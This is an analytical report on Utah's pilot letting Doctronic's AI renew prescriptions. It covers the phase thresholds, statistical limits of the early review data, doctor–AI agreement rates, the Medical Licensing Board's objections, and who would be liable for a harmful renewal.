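- **Sampling:** doctors review at least 10% of cases every month. They also immediately review every case that involves an adverse event or a clinical disagreement.

A severe adverse event or critical system failure also returns the pilot to full review by doctors. The state can modify or cancel Doctronic's pilot, but the company's published agreement has no such rule automatically sending it back to phase one.

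It is unclear whether Doctronic would meet the 95% standard, because the FAQ does not specify how to treat second opinions. In the first five months, reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of the renewals the AI recommended, which would be too low. The figure rises to 97% if a second doctor's approval also counts.

The office is stricter with the newer pilots on the grounds that starting a treatment carries more clinical responsibility. That is fair, since in a renewal a clinician has already chosen the drug and dose. But the risk also depends on the drug. Nolla's AI is allowed to prescribe only low-risk treatments applied to the skin, while Doctronic's is allowed to renew blood thinners. Given the harm a mistake could do, the argument for a published pass mark is at least as strong for Doctronic.

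### A separate count for each group of drugs

Utah later changed how the pilot leaves phase one. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, each medication group now (as of October 2026) advances separately, after pharmacies have filled 250 prescriptions in that group. The office must still approve the move.

This fixes a serious weakness in the original plan. Under its single count, 250 patients who mostly wanted allergy tablets and blood pressure drugs could have ended advance review for blood thinners too, even if doctors had seen hardly any blood thinner requests.

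The FAQ does not define "medication group". The most natural reading is the nine classes on the October 2025 drug list. If so, pharmacies would have to fill 9 × 250 = 2,250 prescriptions before every group could leave phase one. The original agreement does not confirm this reading, and the office may have merged some classes or divided them differently.

The FAQ also does not specify whether phase two's count of 1,000 patients now applies to each group as well or is still a single count. If it applies to each group, the nine groups together would need another 9,000 cases before they all reached phase three. If it is a single count, the common drugs could account for most of it.

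Drug groups would probably move to the next phase at different times, because far more people take blood pressure drugs than glaucoma drops. For a while, a patient might get lisinopril without a doctor reading the request first, but have to wait for a doctor to approve sertraline. Pharmacists would then have more reason to want to know whether a doctor had already read a request. Doctronic promised to tell them which renewals come from its AI, but did not promise to tell them whether a doctor had read the request.

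The date of the change is uncertain. In January 2026, Fortune reported that the count of 250 applied to each medication instead of the whole pilot, and Nolan reported 250 renewals in each category of drug. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, which summarizes a commentary by Michelle Mello, gives the original version, which counts the first 250 patients and then the next 1,000. Mello's account matches the signed contract. The news reports probably reflect what the company or the state told reporters, so the plan may have changed before the contract did.

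### Patients or prescriptions

The agreement sets its threshold in patients, but the FAQ uses prescriptions. The FAQ also gives the old threshold as 250 prescriptions in total, which doesn't match the agreement. Most likely, the original rule used patients and the current one uses prescriptions.

The difference matters because many people take several drugs. Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that lots of patients came back almost immediately for a second prescription, and sometimes a third. If a woman renews lisinopril, amlodipine and atorvastatin, she counts as one patient but three prescriptions, all in the cardiovascular class. The state also learns less about the AI from her three requests than it would from three different people's, because her kidney function is the same each time, and if she forgets to mention a hospital stay once, she will probably forget it again.

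The word "filled" also differs from the agreement, which counts patients "processed through the system". A prescription is normally filled when a pharmacist dispenses the drug, but the agreement's count could include people whose requests the AI escalated. In the first five months, the AI recommended a renewal in 72% of cases. At that rate, Doctronic would need about 350 requests to get 250 recommended renewals, and a few more if some patients never collected their medication.

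### Every case or one in ten

Under the agreement, doctors review every case in phase two, and sampling starts in phase three. Fierce Healthcare reported instead that Doctronic would sample 10% of cases in phase two.

The agreement is the better source. The state's April letter supports it, since it describes a phase two in which clinicians review prescriptions soon after they go out, with random sampling only in phase three. Under Fierce Healthcare's version, phases two and three would be almost the same. The article's 10% figure probably comes from the top of the 5–10% range for phase three. The state could have changed phase two, but the FAQ doesn't list this among the changes to the contract.

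If the 10% figure were right, the pilot would be much riskier. Doctors would go from reading every request before it went out to reading one in ten afterward, without the 1,000 cases meant to show whether the AI can work without advance approval.

### What 250 cases without a serious error would show

If doctors review 250 renewals and find no serious errors, the true error rate could still be above zero, because a system that rarely makes such errors will often make none in 250 cases.

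If the AI makes a serious error in a fraction *p* of renewals, the chance of seeing none in *n* renewals is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The usual 95% upper bound on the error rate is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%, which means solving (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05. When *n* is large, the bound is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The true error rate could be higher, but then the chance of seeing no serious errors would be less than 5%.

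| Renewals with no serious error | 95% upper bound | Serious errors per 10,000 renewals at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2% | 120 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

The AI's real error rate could be far below the bound, at 0.01% or even zero, but 250 clean cases aren't enough to distinguish those rates from 1%. A 1% rate would matter a great deal because, according to Fortune, Doctronic's founders thought tens of thousands of people in Utah might use the service in its first year. A single serious error among the 250 cases would raise the bound to about 1.9%.

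Counting each group separately leaves the bound for any one group at 1.2% after 250 clean cases. Pooling 2,250 clean cases would lower it to about 0.13%, but only for the overall rate in that mix of drugs. The AI could still be much worse at renewing blood thinners than vitamin D.

The calculation also relies on a few assumptions that may not hold:

- **The cases are independent.** Several requests from one patient provide less information than the same number from different patients.
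- **The system stays the same.** Doctronic could tune the AI partway through the count.
- **Later patients resemble the early ones.** People who try a new online service in its first months may be younger or healthier than those who use it later.
- **Doctors notice every serious error.** If they notice only half, the upper bound after 250 apparently clean cases doubles to 2.4%.

The last assumption is especially doubtful because the reviewing doctors mostly have the same information as the AI. If a kidney problem is missing from both the chat and the pharmacy record, the AI and the doctor may both approve a metformin renewal, and the case would count as agreement. In phase one, the doctor also judges the renewal before the patient takes any of the new tablets, so concordance does not measure what happens to the patient afterward. Doctronic must report adverse health outcomes from its renewals,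 but only if it becomes aware of them.

### Rare harms and rarely used drugs

Some mistakes happen only with an unusual kind of patient. If one patient in 1,000 has a combination of illnesses that the AI always gets wrong, there is a 78% chance that a group of 250 patients includes nobody like that, and a 37% chance for a group of 1,000. In those groups, the doctors could review every case perfectly and never see the problem.

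Rarely used drugs are similar. The October 2025 list has 50 entries in the class for inflammation and pain, so 250 prescriptions would average five for each. The real split will be much less even, because common drugs such as albuterol and ibuprofen will probably account for a large share. If a drug makes up 1% of the requests in its group, doctors can expect to see it two or three times before the group reaches 250, and there is about an 8% chance that they won't see it at all. Three clean cases are very weak evidence, because the exact upper bound on the error rate is still 63%.

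That class includes both prednisone and cetirizine. If the classes are the groups, hundreds of easy allergy renewals could help release prednisone from advance review. The published rules neither require a minimum number of reviews for each higher-risk drug nor keep those drugs in phase one for longer, either of which would prevent this.

Deliberate testing could find some of these problems sooner. Testers can write 100 cases in which a patient on prednisone has a dangerous complication, without waiting for 100 such patients. Invented cases are usually tidier than real ones, so they would not replace the doctors' review, but they would be a better test of a rare danger than the first 250 prescriptions, which may not include it.

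### What sampling would catch

By phase three, doctors would read only 5–10% of the renewals each month. Suppose there are 2,000 renewals in a month and two contain serious errors. If doctors review a random 10%, they have a 19% chance of seeing at least one of the two. If they review 5%, the chance is about 10%.

At the same rate, the AI would make 24 serious errors over a year. A 10% sample would have a 92% chance of including at least one, and a 5% sample a 71% chance. The doctors would therefore probably discover that the AI was making serious mistakes, but the 10% sample would include only two or three of the 24 affected patients on average. Sampling is useful for finding patterns of error, but most affected patients would have to rely on the AI's own safeguards, their pharmacist or their own suspicion that something was wrong.

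How Doctronic chooses the sample therefore matters. Schedule B calls for "a structured sampling approach" but doesn't describe it, and the April letter describes the sampling as random. A purely random sample would be mostly renewals for common drugs. Doctors could catch more harmful errors with the same work by reviewing a larger share of renewals for blood thinners and steroids and a smaller random sample of everything else. They would still need the random sample to estimate the overall error rate.

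### Status on 5 December 2026

No drug group is publicly known to have entered phase two. The state said in March and April 2026 that the pilot was in phase one, and Axios reported the same in May. About seven months into the program, Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that there were still "doctors in the loop". The October FAQ explains how a group can advance but does not report that any has. The Utah Department of Commerce had not announced a phase change on its AI news page as of 23 November.

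This is slower than the original plan suggested. If tens of thousands of patients had used the service in its first year, the first 1,250 would have been a small part of the total, and most renewals would have gone through under phase three. Public sources do not show whether the delay came from low demand, the new count for each group, or the office's decision to wait.

Whether Utah extended the agreement is also unknown. The twelve-month term ended around 24 October 2026. To get an extension under the contract, Doctronic had to request one at least 30 days earlier, by about 24 September, and the office had to decide before the term ended. As of 24 October, the FAQ still listed the pilot's term as October 2025 to October 2026 and stated that the office would decide on any continuation, which would not be automatic. Neither the department's November news page nor, as of 1 December, the home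 page of the Utah Office of AI Policy mentions an extension.

An extension of Doctronic's pilot is plausible, since the state was still expanding the program. It had approved three more health pilots by 6 October (Vaidya, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*), although those approvals were for other companies and do not extend Doctronic's pilot.

Doctronic's contract allows one extension of up to 12 months. In February 2026, a committee of the Utah House of Representatives (2026) amended a bill on the sandbox to allow up to two, and the FAQ now gives that as the limit. This fits what Boyd told Fierce Healthcare, that agreements last one to three years. With two full extensions, the pilot could run until October 2028, though Doctronic's contract might have to be amended first.

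Two state records should resolve this. The office's list of authorized pilots is supposed to give each agreement's term. The Utah Legislature also requires the office to report each year, before 30 November, on the agreements it has signed and the sandbox's findings and outcomes. The 2026 report does not appear to be online yet.

If the agreement did lapse, the licensing division's promises not to enforce the rules lapsed with it, and Doctronic could not lawfully move to phase two. But its doctors could still review and sign renewals under the usual telehealth rules, and this would look much like phase one. Being able to renew lisinopril on Doctronic's website in December therefore doesn't show that Utah extended the pilot.

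## What the first results show about its decisions

Whether Utah ends advance review will depend largely on how often doctors agree with the AI. The state published its first figures on this in May 2026, covering about five months of the pilot. Before the launch, officials had relied partly on a company study in which the AI performed a different task.

### The study of 500 urgent care visits

*Toward the Autonomous AI Doctor* (Hayat, Kudrautsau et al., 2025), which Doctronic released in July 2025, compared the company's AI with human clinicians in 500 consecutive online urgent care visits from the first week of March 2025. The most common conditions were sinusitis, flu and bronchitis, and the median age was 39. All eight authors, including Pavelle and Oskowitz, own equity in Doctronic.

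Each patient chatted with the AI first. It took a history and wrote a note with several possible diagnoses and a plan for tests and treatment. A physician or another qualified clinician received that note, saw the patient by video and wrote a second one. A language model from OpenAI then compared the two notes, with these results:

- The AI's top diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of visits.
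- At least one of the AI's top four diagnoses matched in 95.4%.
- The treatment plans were compatible in 99.2%, or 496 of the 500 visits.

A physician reviewed the 97 visits in which the model had classified the AI's and the clinician's top diagnoses as different. (A match rate of 81% would leave 95.) The physician preferred the AI's note in 35 visits and the clinician's in 9. In 36 the diagnoses were really the same, and 17 were unclear. The result favors the AI, but the physician could easily tell which notes the AI had written.

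The main weakness is that the clinicians had the AI's note before they met the patient. Hayat and colleagues acknowledged that this may have biased the clinicians toward the AI's conclusions. The researchers also did not follow the patients to see who was right, and wrote that their findings "show agreement, not accuracy".

The 99.2% figure also depends on a loose standard for a match. The AI's plans often cover several illnesses at once, so they are likely to include whatever the clinician chooses. The model separately scored how similarly a clinician would interpret the two notes, and the average was only 6.1 out of 10.

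For example, the paper's appendix includes the case of a 41-year-old woman with a sore throat. The AI's most likely diagnosis was a cold, but it suggested a strep test and an antibiotic if the test was positive. The clinician learned that the woman's daughter had just had strep and decided to treat the woman for it. The model counted the plans as matching. The clinician also wrote "Reviewed plan of care from intake with patient" in the note, which suggests the clinician was working from the AI's plan.

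The model could also be too strict. For a man who had trouble swallowing, both notes called for an endoscopy and a daily acid-reducing drug, yet the model marked the plans as different. Errors in both directions make the 99.2% less precise than it looks. The paper's margin of error, 98.1% to 99.8%, accounts for chance variation in a sample of 500 visits but not for mistakes by the model that judged them.

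### Why the study does not measure renewals

An urgent care clinician has to work out what is causing a new problem, but in a renewal, someone else has already made the diagnosis and chosen the drug. The remaining decision is whether the patient should keep taking it.

Another patient in the appendix shows the difference. She was a 66-year-old nurse with a white coating in her throat who took valsartan and hydrochlorothiazide for high blood pressure and levothyroxine for her thyroid. The AI and the clinician both diagnosed thrush, a yeast infection, and suggested the same antifungal drug. She had not come about her three regular drugs, so neither plan addressed whether she should stay on them, which is the first thing a study of renewals would have examined.

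The AI also suggested ibuprofen for her pain. Ibuprofen can injure the kidneys when taken with valsartan and a diuretic such as hydrochlorothiazide, particularly in older people. A few doses might have done no harm, and the clinician did not prescribe it. But a renewal system has to detect this kind of interaction, and the model that compared the two plans still rated them as matching. Because the diagnoses matched too, the case was not among the 97 that the physician reviewed. The renewal service now uses a separate drug database, which should catch such combinations.

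The study shows that the AI can take a history by chat and write a plan that telehealth clinicians rarely contradict, which are useful skills for renewing prescriptions. But the study did not test whether the AI can recognize when a patient should stop a drug, which is the most important part of handling renewals.

The results nevertheless convinced Pavelle and Oskowitz that their system could renew prescriptions safely, according to Managed Healthcare Executive (2026). Utah officials said the comparison had helped them decide to go ahead, Medical Economics (2026) reported. In January 2026, a spokesperson for the Department of Commerce told Axios that the AI's prescription recommendations had matched those of human doctors in more than 99% of cases. The spokesperson was wrong, because the study had compared whole treatment plans for new complaints. When doctors later reviewed the AI's renewal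 recommendations, they agreed with 91% of them.

### The first five months

The state's data sheet from May 2026 is the first public evidence about real renewals. According to TechTarget, the AI recommended a renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28% because of complications, a need for new lab work or similar concerns. The reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals. For the other 9%, they wanted more information, such as a lab result to confirm the renewal was appropriate. They judged 69% of the escalations appropriate and 31% overly cautious.

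Out of 100 requests, this works out as follows:

| What the AI did | What the first doctor thought | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended a renewal | Appropriate | 65 |
| Recommended a renewal | More information needed | 7 |
| Escalated | Appropriate | 19 |
| Escalated | Overly cautious | 9 |

In phase one, a doctor reads all 100. If the AI made the same decisions in a later phase, 72 renewals would go to the pharmacy before any doctor had read them. Those 72 include the seven that the first doctor did not want to approve yet.

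When a doctor wanted more information, the renewal might still have been harmless, because the missing test might have been normal. But in phase two, the doctor would ask for the test after the patient could already have collected the drug, and in phase three, the doctor usually wouldn't see the case. With 1,000 requests in phase three, the AI would issue about 720 renewals, including 65 that a doctor would have questioned. Doctors would review 5–10% of the renewals at random, so they would see between three and seven of those 65 on average.

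The first doctors thought that about 26 of the 100 requests in the table needed a doctor's attention or more information. These were the 19 appropriate escalations and the seven renewals they questioned. The AI escalated 19 of the 26, or about three-quarters, and recommended renewal for the rest. This is a more demanding test than the 91% figure, and probably the most useful number in the results for safety, because the later phases rely on the AI to pick out the patients who need a doctor.

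At the first review, the AI was too cautious in about nine requests out of 100 and not cautious enough in about seven. It recommended almost as many renewals as the doctors would have approved, 72 against 74, but partly for different patients. Its unnecessary escalations do not protect the patients whose requests it should have escalated, such as one whose kidney test is missing. The state's slides for the Medical Board, which probably date from June, describe the system as "generally showing overcaution", which is true of the escalations but not of the renewals the doctors would not have approved.

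### The second review

When the first doctor wanted more information, a second doctor reviewed the case. The state also reported a higher figure of 97%, which counts the renewals that at least one doctor found appropriate, according to Fierce Healthcare. Neither doctor accepted about two of the 72 recommended renewals.

The second doctor therefore approved roughly two-thirds of the renewals that the first had questioned. The data sheet treats this as ordinary disagreement between reviewers, which is reasonable, since some doctors want a blood test from the past six months while others accept one from last year.

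However, a second review of only the disagreements can never lower the agreement rate. If two doctors decided by tossing coins, the first would agree with the AI on about half the renewals and the second on about half of the rest, giving an agreement rate of about 75%.

A fair second review would include renewals that the first doctor approved. If a second doctor questioned only 5% of those, the share that both doctors accepted would be about 86%. The 5% is invented to show how much the choice of rule can change the result. The 91% figure is a better summary than 97% because it uses one doctor's opinion of every recommended renewal.

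Comparing the AI's two kinds of mistake raises a similar problem. The published accounts describe a second review of questioned renewals, but not of escalations that the first doctor called overly cautious. A second doctor might have found some of those escalations sensible. Comparing 97% for renewals with 31% for escalations therefore makes the AI look more cautious than it would if both had received the same review.

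### Whether the doctors agree with each other

The State of Utah makes the stronger claim in its slides that clinicians agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other. If so, some of the 9% disagreement may reflect differences between doctors, and even a very good system couldn't reach 100% agreement.

The slides do not report how often the doctors agreed with each other. Measuring this would require two doctors to review the same cases, including easy ones, without seeing each other's decisions. The second review in the data sheet cannot provide this measure because it covered only cases that the first doctor had questioned. The two doctors disagreed on most of those cases. The state may have run another comparison that it has not described.

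Equal agreement would also not prove equal safety, because trivial and dangerous disagreements count the same. The state's severity ratings help distinguish them, but only in cases where a doctor noticed a problem.

### Who reviewed the cases and what they saw

The reviewing doctors worked for Doctronic. They are licensed and put their names on the renewals, which gives them a reason to be careful, and they did question some of the AI's recommendations. But the company needs high agreement to leave phase one, so its own doctors are not ideal judges of whether it has succeeded.

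A subtler problem is automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's recommendation too much. The American College of Physicians raised it in its June letter to the Medical Board. A doctor who has approved 40 sensible recommendations in a row may read the next one less carefully. If the doctors see the AI's recommendation before they decide, as the clinicians in the 2025 study did, the 91% figure could overstate how often they would have reached the same decision on their own.

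Doctronic could test for this by hiding the AI's recommendation from some of the doctors and comparing their decisions with those of doctors who saw it. It could also slip in invented cases in which the AI wrongly recommends a renewal, and count how many the doctors catch. If they caught only half, the state would know that a doctor's approval in phase one was weak evidence that a renewal was safe.

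The doctors also judged each renewal "based on the information the AI had gathered", so their agreement is weak evidence that no problems were missing from that information.

The American College of Physicians argued that agreement rates alone do not show that the system is safe for independent use. It wanted an evaluation to measure whether the AI misses important problems, contributes to medication errors, wrongly approves or denies renewals, or works less well for historically underserved patients. Apart from the doctors' opinions of the approvals and escalations, the published accounts of the data sheet include none of these measurements.

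### How many cases there were

Neither Fierce Healthcare nor TechTarget gives the number of cases behind these percentages, though Fierce Healthcare describes the sample as small. The number matters because small samples can give misleading percentages by chance. The table shows the approximate 95% margin of error for three possible totals:

| Total requests, if there were | Recommended renewals | Range around 91% | Range around 97% |
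|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 72 | 82–96% | 90–99% |
| 250 | 180 | 86–94% | 93–99% |
| 1,000 | 720 | 89–93% | 95–98% |

With 100 requests, the true rate of agreement at first review could plausibly be as low as 82%. With 1,000, it would probably be within two or three points of 91%. These ranges assume the requests are independent, so they would be wider if many came from the same patients.

The published accounts also give only one agreement rate for all the drugs combined. If 80% of the recommended renewals were for simple drugs, and doctors agreed with 95% of those but only 75% of the others, the overall rate would still be 91%. The state now lets each group of drugs leave phase one separately, so it will need separate results for blood thinners, antidepressants and each of the other groups.

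No later results for the pilot appear to be public. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process* states that the office expects companies' quarterly reports to come with a public report or announcement, which should at least give the current phase and the dates of any changes. There has been time for two more reports since the data sheet came out in May.

### The missing comparison with ordinary renewals

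A 9% rate of questioned renewals may be normal, though it sounds high. If a second doctor reviewed 100 renewals that a busy clinic had approved, they might also want more information for nine of them, or for 20. The AI would then be no worse than the existing system, and possibly better.

The state has not published such a comparison. In its May memorandum, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy argued that ordinary renewals often get little individual review, but it gave no error rate for them.

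Evidence from urgent care suggests that human doctors are an imperfect standard for judging an AI. Hayat and colleagues cite a study of another company's AI in 461 online visits at Cedars-Sinai, a Los Angeles health system. The AI and the clinicians agreed in 56.8% of visits. Expert reviewers rated the AI's recommendations optimal in 77.1% of cases and the clinicians' in 67.1%, so a system that always agreed with the clinicians would have scored lower than the AI.

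Those patients had new complaints such as coughs and urinary infections, so the percentages don't apply to renewals. But Utah could copy the approach by collecting a few hundred ordinary renewals and a few hundred from Doctronic, removing anything that shows who made the decision, and having outside doctors review them all with the patients' full records. If the doctors questioned 9% of both groups, Doctronic would have good evidence that its AI is as safe as current practice. If they questioned 3% of the ordinary renewals and 9% of the AI's, the state would have a strong reason to keep the advance review.

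The two groups would need similar patients and drugs. If a clinic's renewals included more frail older people, whose cases are harder, a simple comparison would make the AI look better than it is.

### How serious the disagreements were

The severity ratings are more reassuring than the agreement rates. About three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported on its web page about the pilot that Doctronic had used a published medical risk scale to analyze the cases in which its AI and the supervising doctors disagreed. All the reported cases were rated "no risk", "minor risk" or "minor-to-moderate risk".

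This suggests that most disagreements were about things like an overdue test, and the AI was not repeatedly trying to renew drugs that could kill the patient. The slides for the Medical Board similarly describe the risks as "generally mild".

However, Doctronic rated its own cases, and the office had received only two monthly reports by then. The word "generally", used later, also allows for a few worse cases, though none appear in the slides. A fuller report would give the number of cases in each category and separate the two types of disagreement. An unnecessary escalation of a vitamin D request belongs in "no risk", and a large number of those could make a few renewals with moderate risk hard to notice.

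The ratings also leave out any mistakes that the AI and the doctor both made. Those are the hardest to find and could be the most serious, because the prescription goes to the pharmacy.

### Reported incidents

The office also stated on the same page that neither Doctronic nor the public had reported any serious safety incidents. This covers the period from the pilot's start in mid-December 2025 to about mid-March 2026. The office had received some complaints unrelated to safety and passed them on to the company.

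This is good news, but it is too early to show much about the AI's safety. A doctor had approved every renewal, so the results reflect the doctors' decisions as well as the AI's. The period was also so short that a patient who received a 90-day supply in January would still have been taking it in mid-March. An allergic reaction might have shown up by then, but the damage from months on the wrong dose of a thyroid drug might not.

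Some harms are also hard to connect to a renewal. If an older man on a blood pressure drug faints and breaks his hip, his family may blame his age. The hospital might suspect the drug without knowing that Doctronic renewed it. To find such cases, someone would have to contact patients after a few weeks or check their later hospital records. Hayat and colleagues similarly recommended that future studies follow up with patients to see whether the treatment plans worked.

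### The independent review

The state has not published any results from its independent review, and the public accounts do not name the reviewer or describe the method.

The slides list both an "independent 3rd party evaluation" and "third-party validation of reported data". These could be the same project, but they sound different. Validation could mean checking Doctronic's records to confirm that doctors agreed with 91% of the recommendations. This would catch errors in the company's reporting, but not errors in the doctors' judgment. In an evaluation, outside doctors would judge the cases themselves.

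The most useful evaluation would include many renewals that Doctronic's doctors approved. If the outside doctors saw only the disputed cases, they could not find errors that everyone had missed. They would also need laboratory results and notes from the patients' clinics, to have more information than the first reviewers had. They could then check, for example, how many patients with an approved metformin renewal had a kidney test result that should have stopped it.

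### Evidence of benefit

Utah has published much less about whether the service helps patients. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy gave only anecdotes in its update from around March. People mentioned that the service works in several languages, is open at all hours and responds immediately. Some pharmacists found it convenient when a patient needed a new authorization.

The office had left most outcome measures for later phases, but in its memorandum of 6 May it says that the speed of renewals, adherence, efficiency and cost "are being tracked". Neither Fierce Healthcare nor TechTarget reports results for these measures from the May data sheet. The memorandum describes shorter waits, easier access for rural patients and better adherence as prospective benefits.

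Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that repeat use was "off the charts". Each request was limited to one renewal, so anyone with three drugs had to use the service three times. Repeat use would be better evidence that patients found the service easy to use if they came back months later, when their next renewal was due.

The phase-one figures give a rough idea of how much work the AI could save doctors, who now read every request. In phase three, out of every 100 requests, they would read the 28 that the AI escalates and about four to seven of the 72 it renews, or roughly a third of the total. If Doctronic could eliminate the nine overcautious escalations without missing any necessary ones, doctors would read about a quarter. These estimates exclude the time doctors would spend on calls from pharmacists and on correcting mistakes.

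For patients, the main benefit would be fewer days without medicine. Doctronic may already have much of the data to measure this, because pharmacy records include the date a patient collected each supply and how long it should have lasted. A woman who takes one tablet a day and collected 90 on 1 January and another 90 on 20 April went about 19 days without any, unless she had some left over. The company could compare these gaps before and after patients started using the service.

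Even that comparison could mislead, because people may turn to Doctronic just after an unusually long gap, when their usual doctor is away or they have moved, and their next gap would probably be shorter anyway. A fairer test would compare Doctronic users with similar patients who also ran out of refills but used an ordinary clinic. The state would then know whether the AI had prevented missed doses or mostly given people a more convenient way to get renewals they would have received on time.

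## Who oversees the system and who answers for an error

Most of what the state knows about the pilot comes from Doctronic. The October 2025 agreement, which the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy published, requires the company to send the office a monthly report that includes:

- the number of renewal requests the AI accepted and denied
- how many of each a doctor reviewed, and how often the doctor agreed
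- trends that Doctronic's own doctors have noticed
- complaints from users
- an analysis of the program's impact and an assessment of the technology
- excerpts from a random sample of cases

Doctronic must also tell the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy about any adverse health outcome it learns of, but the agreement sets no deadline. If a patient died after a renewal, Doctronic could arguably wait until its next monthly report to disclose it. Companies in the state's newer care pathway pilots have 24 hours to report a severe adverse event, according to the office's October 2026 FAQ.

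Within 30 days of the agreement's end, the company must give the state a final report on injuries to users, lawsuits and complaints. If Utah did not extend the pilot, that report was due around 23 November 2026. Utah's public-records law applies to the office, so anyone can request the reports, though the state may withhold parts of them.

The sandbox law also requires the office to audit Doctronic. The office says it verifies the key figures, starting with safety, and uses patients' first-hand accounts in its audits. It does not explain how it checks a figure such as the agreement rate. For the care pathway pilots, it says outside auditing firms and academic groups review the decision logs and try to break the safeguards.

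Patients can complain to three offices. General concerns about the AI go to the Office of AI Policy, complaints about a licensed doctor go to the licensing division, and complaints about deceptive business practices go to the Division of Consumer Protection. The AI has no license, so the licensing division cannot suspend it the way it could suspend a doctor.

The Office of AI Policy can shut down the pilot by ending the agreement at any time and for any reason, and Doctronic loses its protection as soon as it receives notice. The office can also order extra safeguards. If the company breaks one of its duties, the office can demand a plan to fix the problem and void the agreement if the plan is inadequate. But the agreement has no recall procedure. If the state stopped the pilot because the AI had been renewing a drug unsafely, the agreement wouldn't require anyone to call patients, who might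 still have up to 90 days of tablets at home.

A five-member board of AI specialists, none of them doctors, was overseeing the program in July 2026, according to the Associated Press report carried by ABC News. Physicians on the state's healthcare AI advisory group only give advice. Slides from the State of Utah give a partial list of the group, and five of the 12 people on it are physicians.

### The Medical Board asks the state to stop

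The Utah Medical Licensing Board played no part in approving the pilot, although Doctronic's proposal described the pilot as a chance for the board to "learn from the experience" and write suitable policies. Alan Smith, the board's chair, told the Associated Press that he and his colleagues learned of the program from news reports about its launch in January.

Boyd described the safeguards to the board at its March meeting. On 20 April, 11 of the 14 members signed a letter asking the state to suspend the program immediately, "pending further discussion". Besides arguing that every renewal needs a clinician's reassessment, the Utah Medical Licensing Board objected that it had heard about the agreement only after patients could use the system. It wanted people with medical backgrounds to review all such proposals in advance, and accused the state of letting "AI or other financial motivations"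 override that duty. (The Associated Press dated the letter to March.)

Steinagel and Boyd refused the next day. In their reply, published by the Utah Division of Professional Licensing, they argued that a doctor was reviewing every renewal, so the program was "already operating safely at the standard of care". They also wrote that several medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before launch, and that the state had no financial interest in the outcome. In a footnote, they objected that, under Utah's open-meetings law, the board should have produced its letter in a public meeting.

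The footnote may be right about procedure, but it does not address the medical concerns. The earlier review by other professionals is a better answer, though it doesn't explain why the state left out the board that advises its own licensing division. The state did not need the board's consent because the board is only advisory. Smith, speaking for himself, summarized the message as "no, you don't have a say in it".

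The two sides have cooperated more since then. In their reply, the directors invited the board to review the pilot's data, comment on future proposals and suggest specialists. In slides probably from the board's June meeting, the state asked for help evaluating about 40 new proposals. By October, the board's AI working group was meeting regularly with the Office of AI Policy. The office described the board's criticism as "a feature of the arrangement rather than a problem with it". Its FAQ does not give the working group a vote on whether Doctronic moves to phase two.

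### How long the state's reason would hold

The state's main reason for refusing will no longer apply after phase one ends. In phase two, some patients would take the drug before a doctor had read their case, and in phase three, doctors would never read most cases.

The state would then have to defend the program using the program's results. But a high rate of agreement between the doctors and the AI would resolve only part of the board's objection, because the doctors mostly see the same limited information as the AI. Even in phase one, calling the doctors' review "the standard of care" assumes that reading the AI's notes is a sufficient reassessment.

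The best time to settle the disagreement is before the first group of drugs leaves phase one. The office could publish the results for that group and ask the board for a written opinion. Debating the opinion in a public board meeting would also deal with the directors' complaint about procedure.

### Who would answer for a harmful renewal

Suppose Doctronic renews metformin for the woman whose kidney score has fallen to 28 and who hasn't opened the message from her clinic, and she ends up in intensive care with lactic acidosis.

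Her most obvious claim is against Doctronic, which the agreement makes "fully responsible" for properly monitoring and operating the service. What she would have to prove is less clear. If a court treated the renewal as medical care, it would ask whether a reasonable clinician would have renewed metformin without seeing a kidney test result. If it treated the software as a product, it might ask whether the product was defective because it never required that result.

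A doctor who signs a prescription is normally responsible for problems it causes. Michelle Mello said in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that it is uncertain whether the company behind an AI has the same responsibility. Courts have not decided, mostly because few people have brought such claims.

In phase one, a doctor would have read the patient's case and approved it, so an ordinary malpractice claim against that doctor is possible. In phase three, the doctor named on the prescription might never have heard of the patient.

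The state's public statements about that doctor seem to conflict with its own contract. In its FAQ, the Office of AI Policy says there is "an accountable practitioner behind every order" and that the licensing standards for the responsible clinicians are "untouched". But in the agreement, the licensing division promises not to discipline a doctor who merely serves as the named prescriber and has no contact with the patient or another provider. The office also says every clinical agreement names the professionals responsible for the AI, but Doctronic's published agreement names no doctor.

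The woman could still sue the doctor, because the agreement does not limit private lawsuits. She could argue that the doctor was negligent in allowing a prescription to be issued in their name without reading it, and the doctor could reply that the state had approved the arrangement. A lawsuit can compensate her, while the licensing division can stop a careless doctor from treating anyone else.

The waiver also gives doctors an incentive to stay out of a case, because a doctor who sees something worrying and phones the patient loses its protection. Most doctors would presumably call anyway, but the state could remove this incentive by protecting doctors who step in to correct the AI.

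**The pharmacist.** The agreement gives pharmacists no special protection, so their usual duties still apply. In this example, the pharmacist probably could not see the kidney result either and would bear little responsibility. The pharmacist would bear more if the AI renewed sildenafil for a man whose pharmacy also supplied his nitroglycerin. A pharmacist is supposed to notice that combination whether a doctor or an AI authorized the prescription.

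**The state.** Doctronic agreed to cover claims against the two state offices and their staff that arise from its work in the pilot, but this protects them only if the company can pay. The woman is unlikely to get money from Utah because governments are usually hard to sue over decisions to permit something. State officials would have to answer mainly to the legislature, which receives the office's report on its pilots each year.

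### The terms of service

The agreement preserves patients' right to sue, but it does not stop Doctronic from limiting their remedies in its terms of service, which the company had tried to do.

In its May 2026 memorandum, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy quoted a clause stating that Doctronic "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice". The same paragraph said the service did not create a doctor–patient relationship and ruled out liability for harm from delayed care. The terms also capped damages for each claim at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. At $4 per renewal, a patient would have needed more than 50 renewals in six months to raise the cap above $200.

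US courts often refuse to enforce waivers of medical negligence, so they might not have enforced these clauses. The clauses could still have discouraged patients from suing or made it harder for them to find a lawyer.

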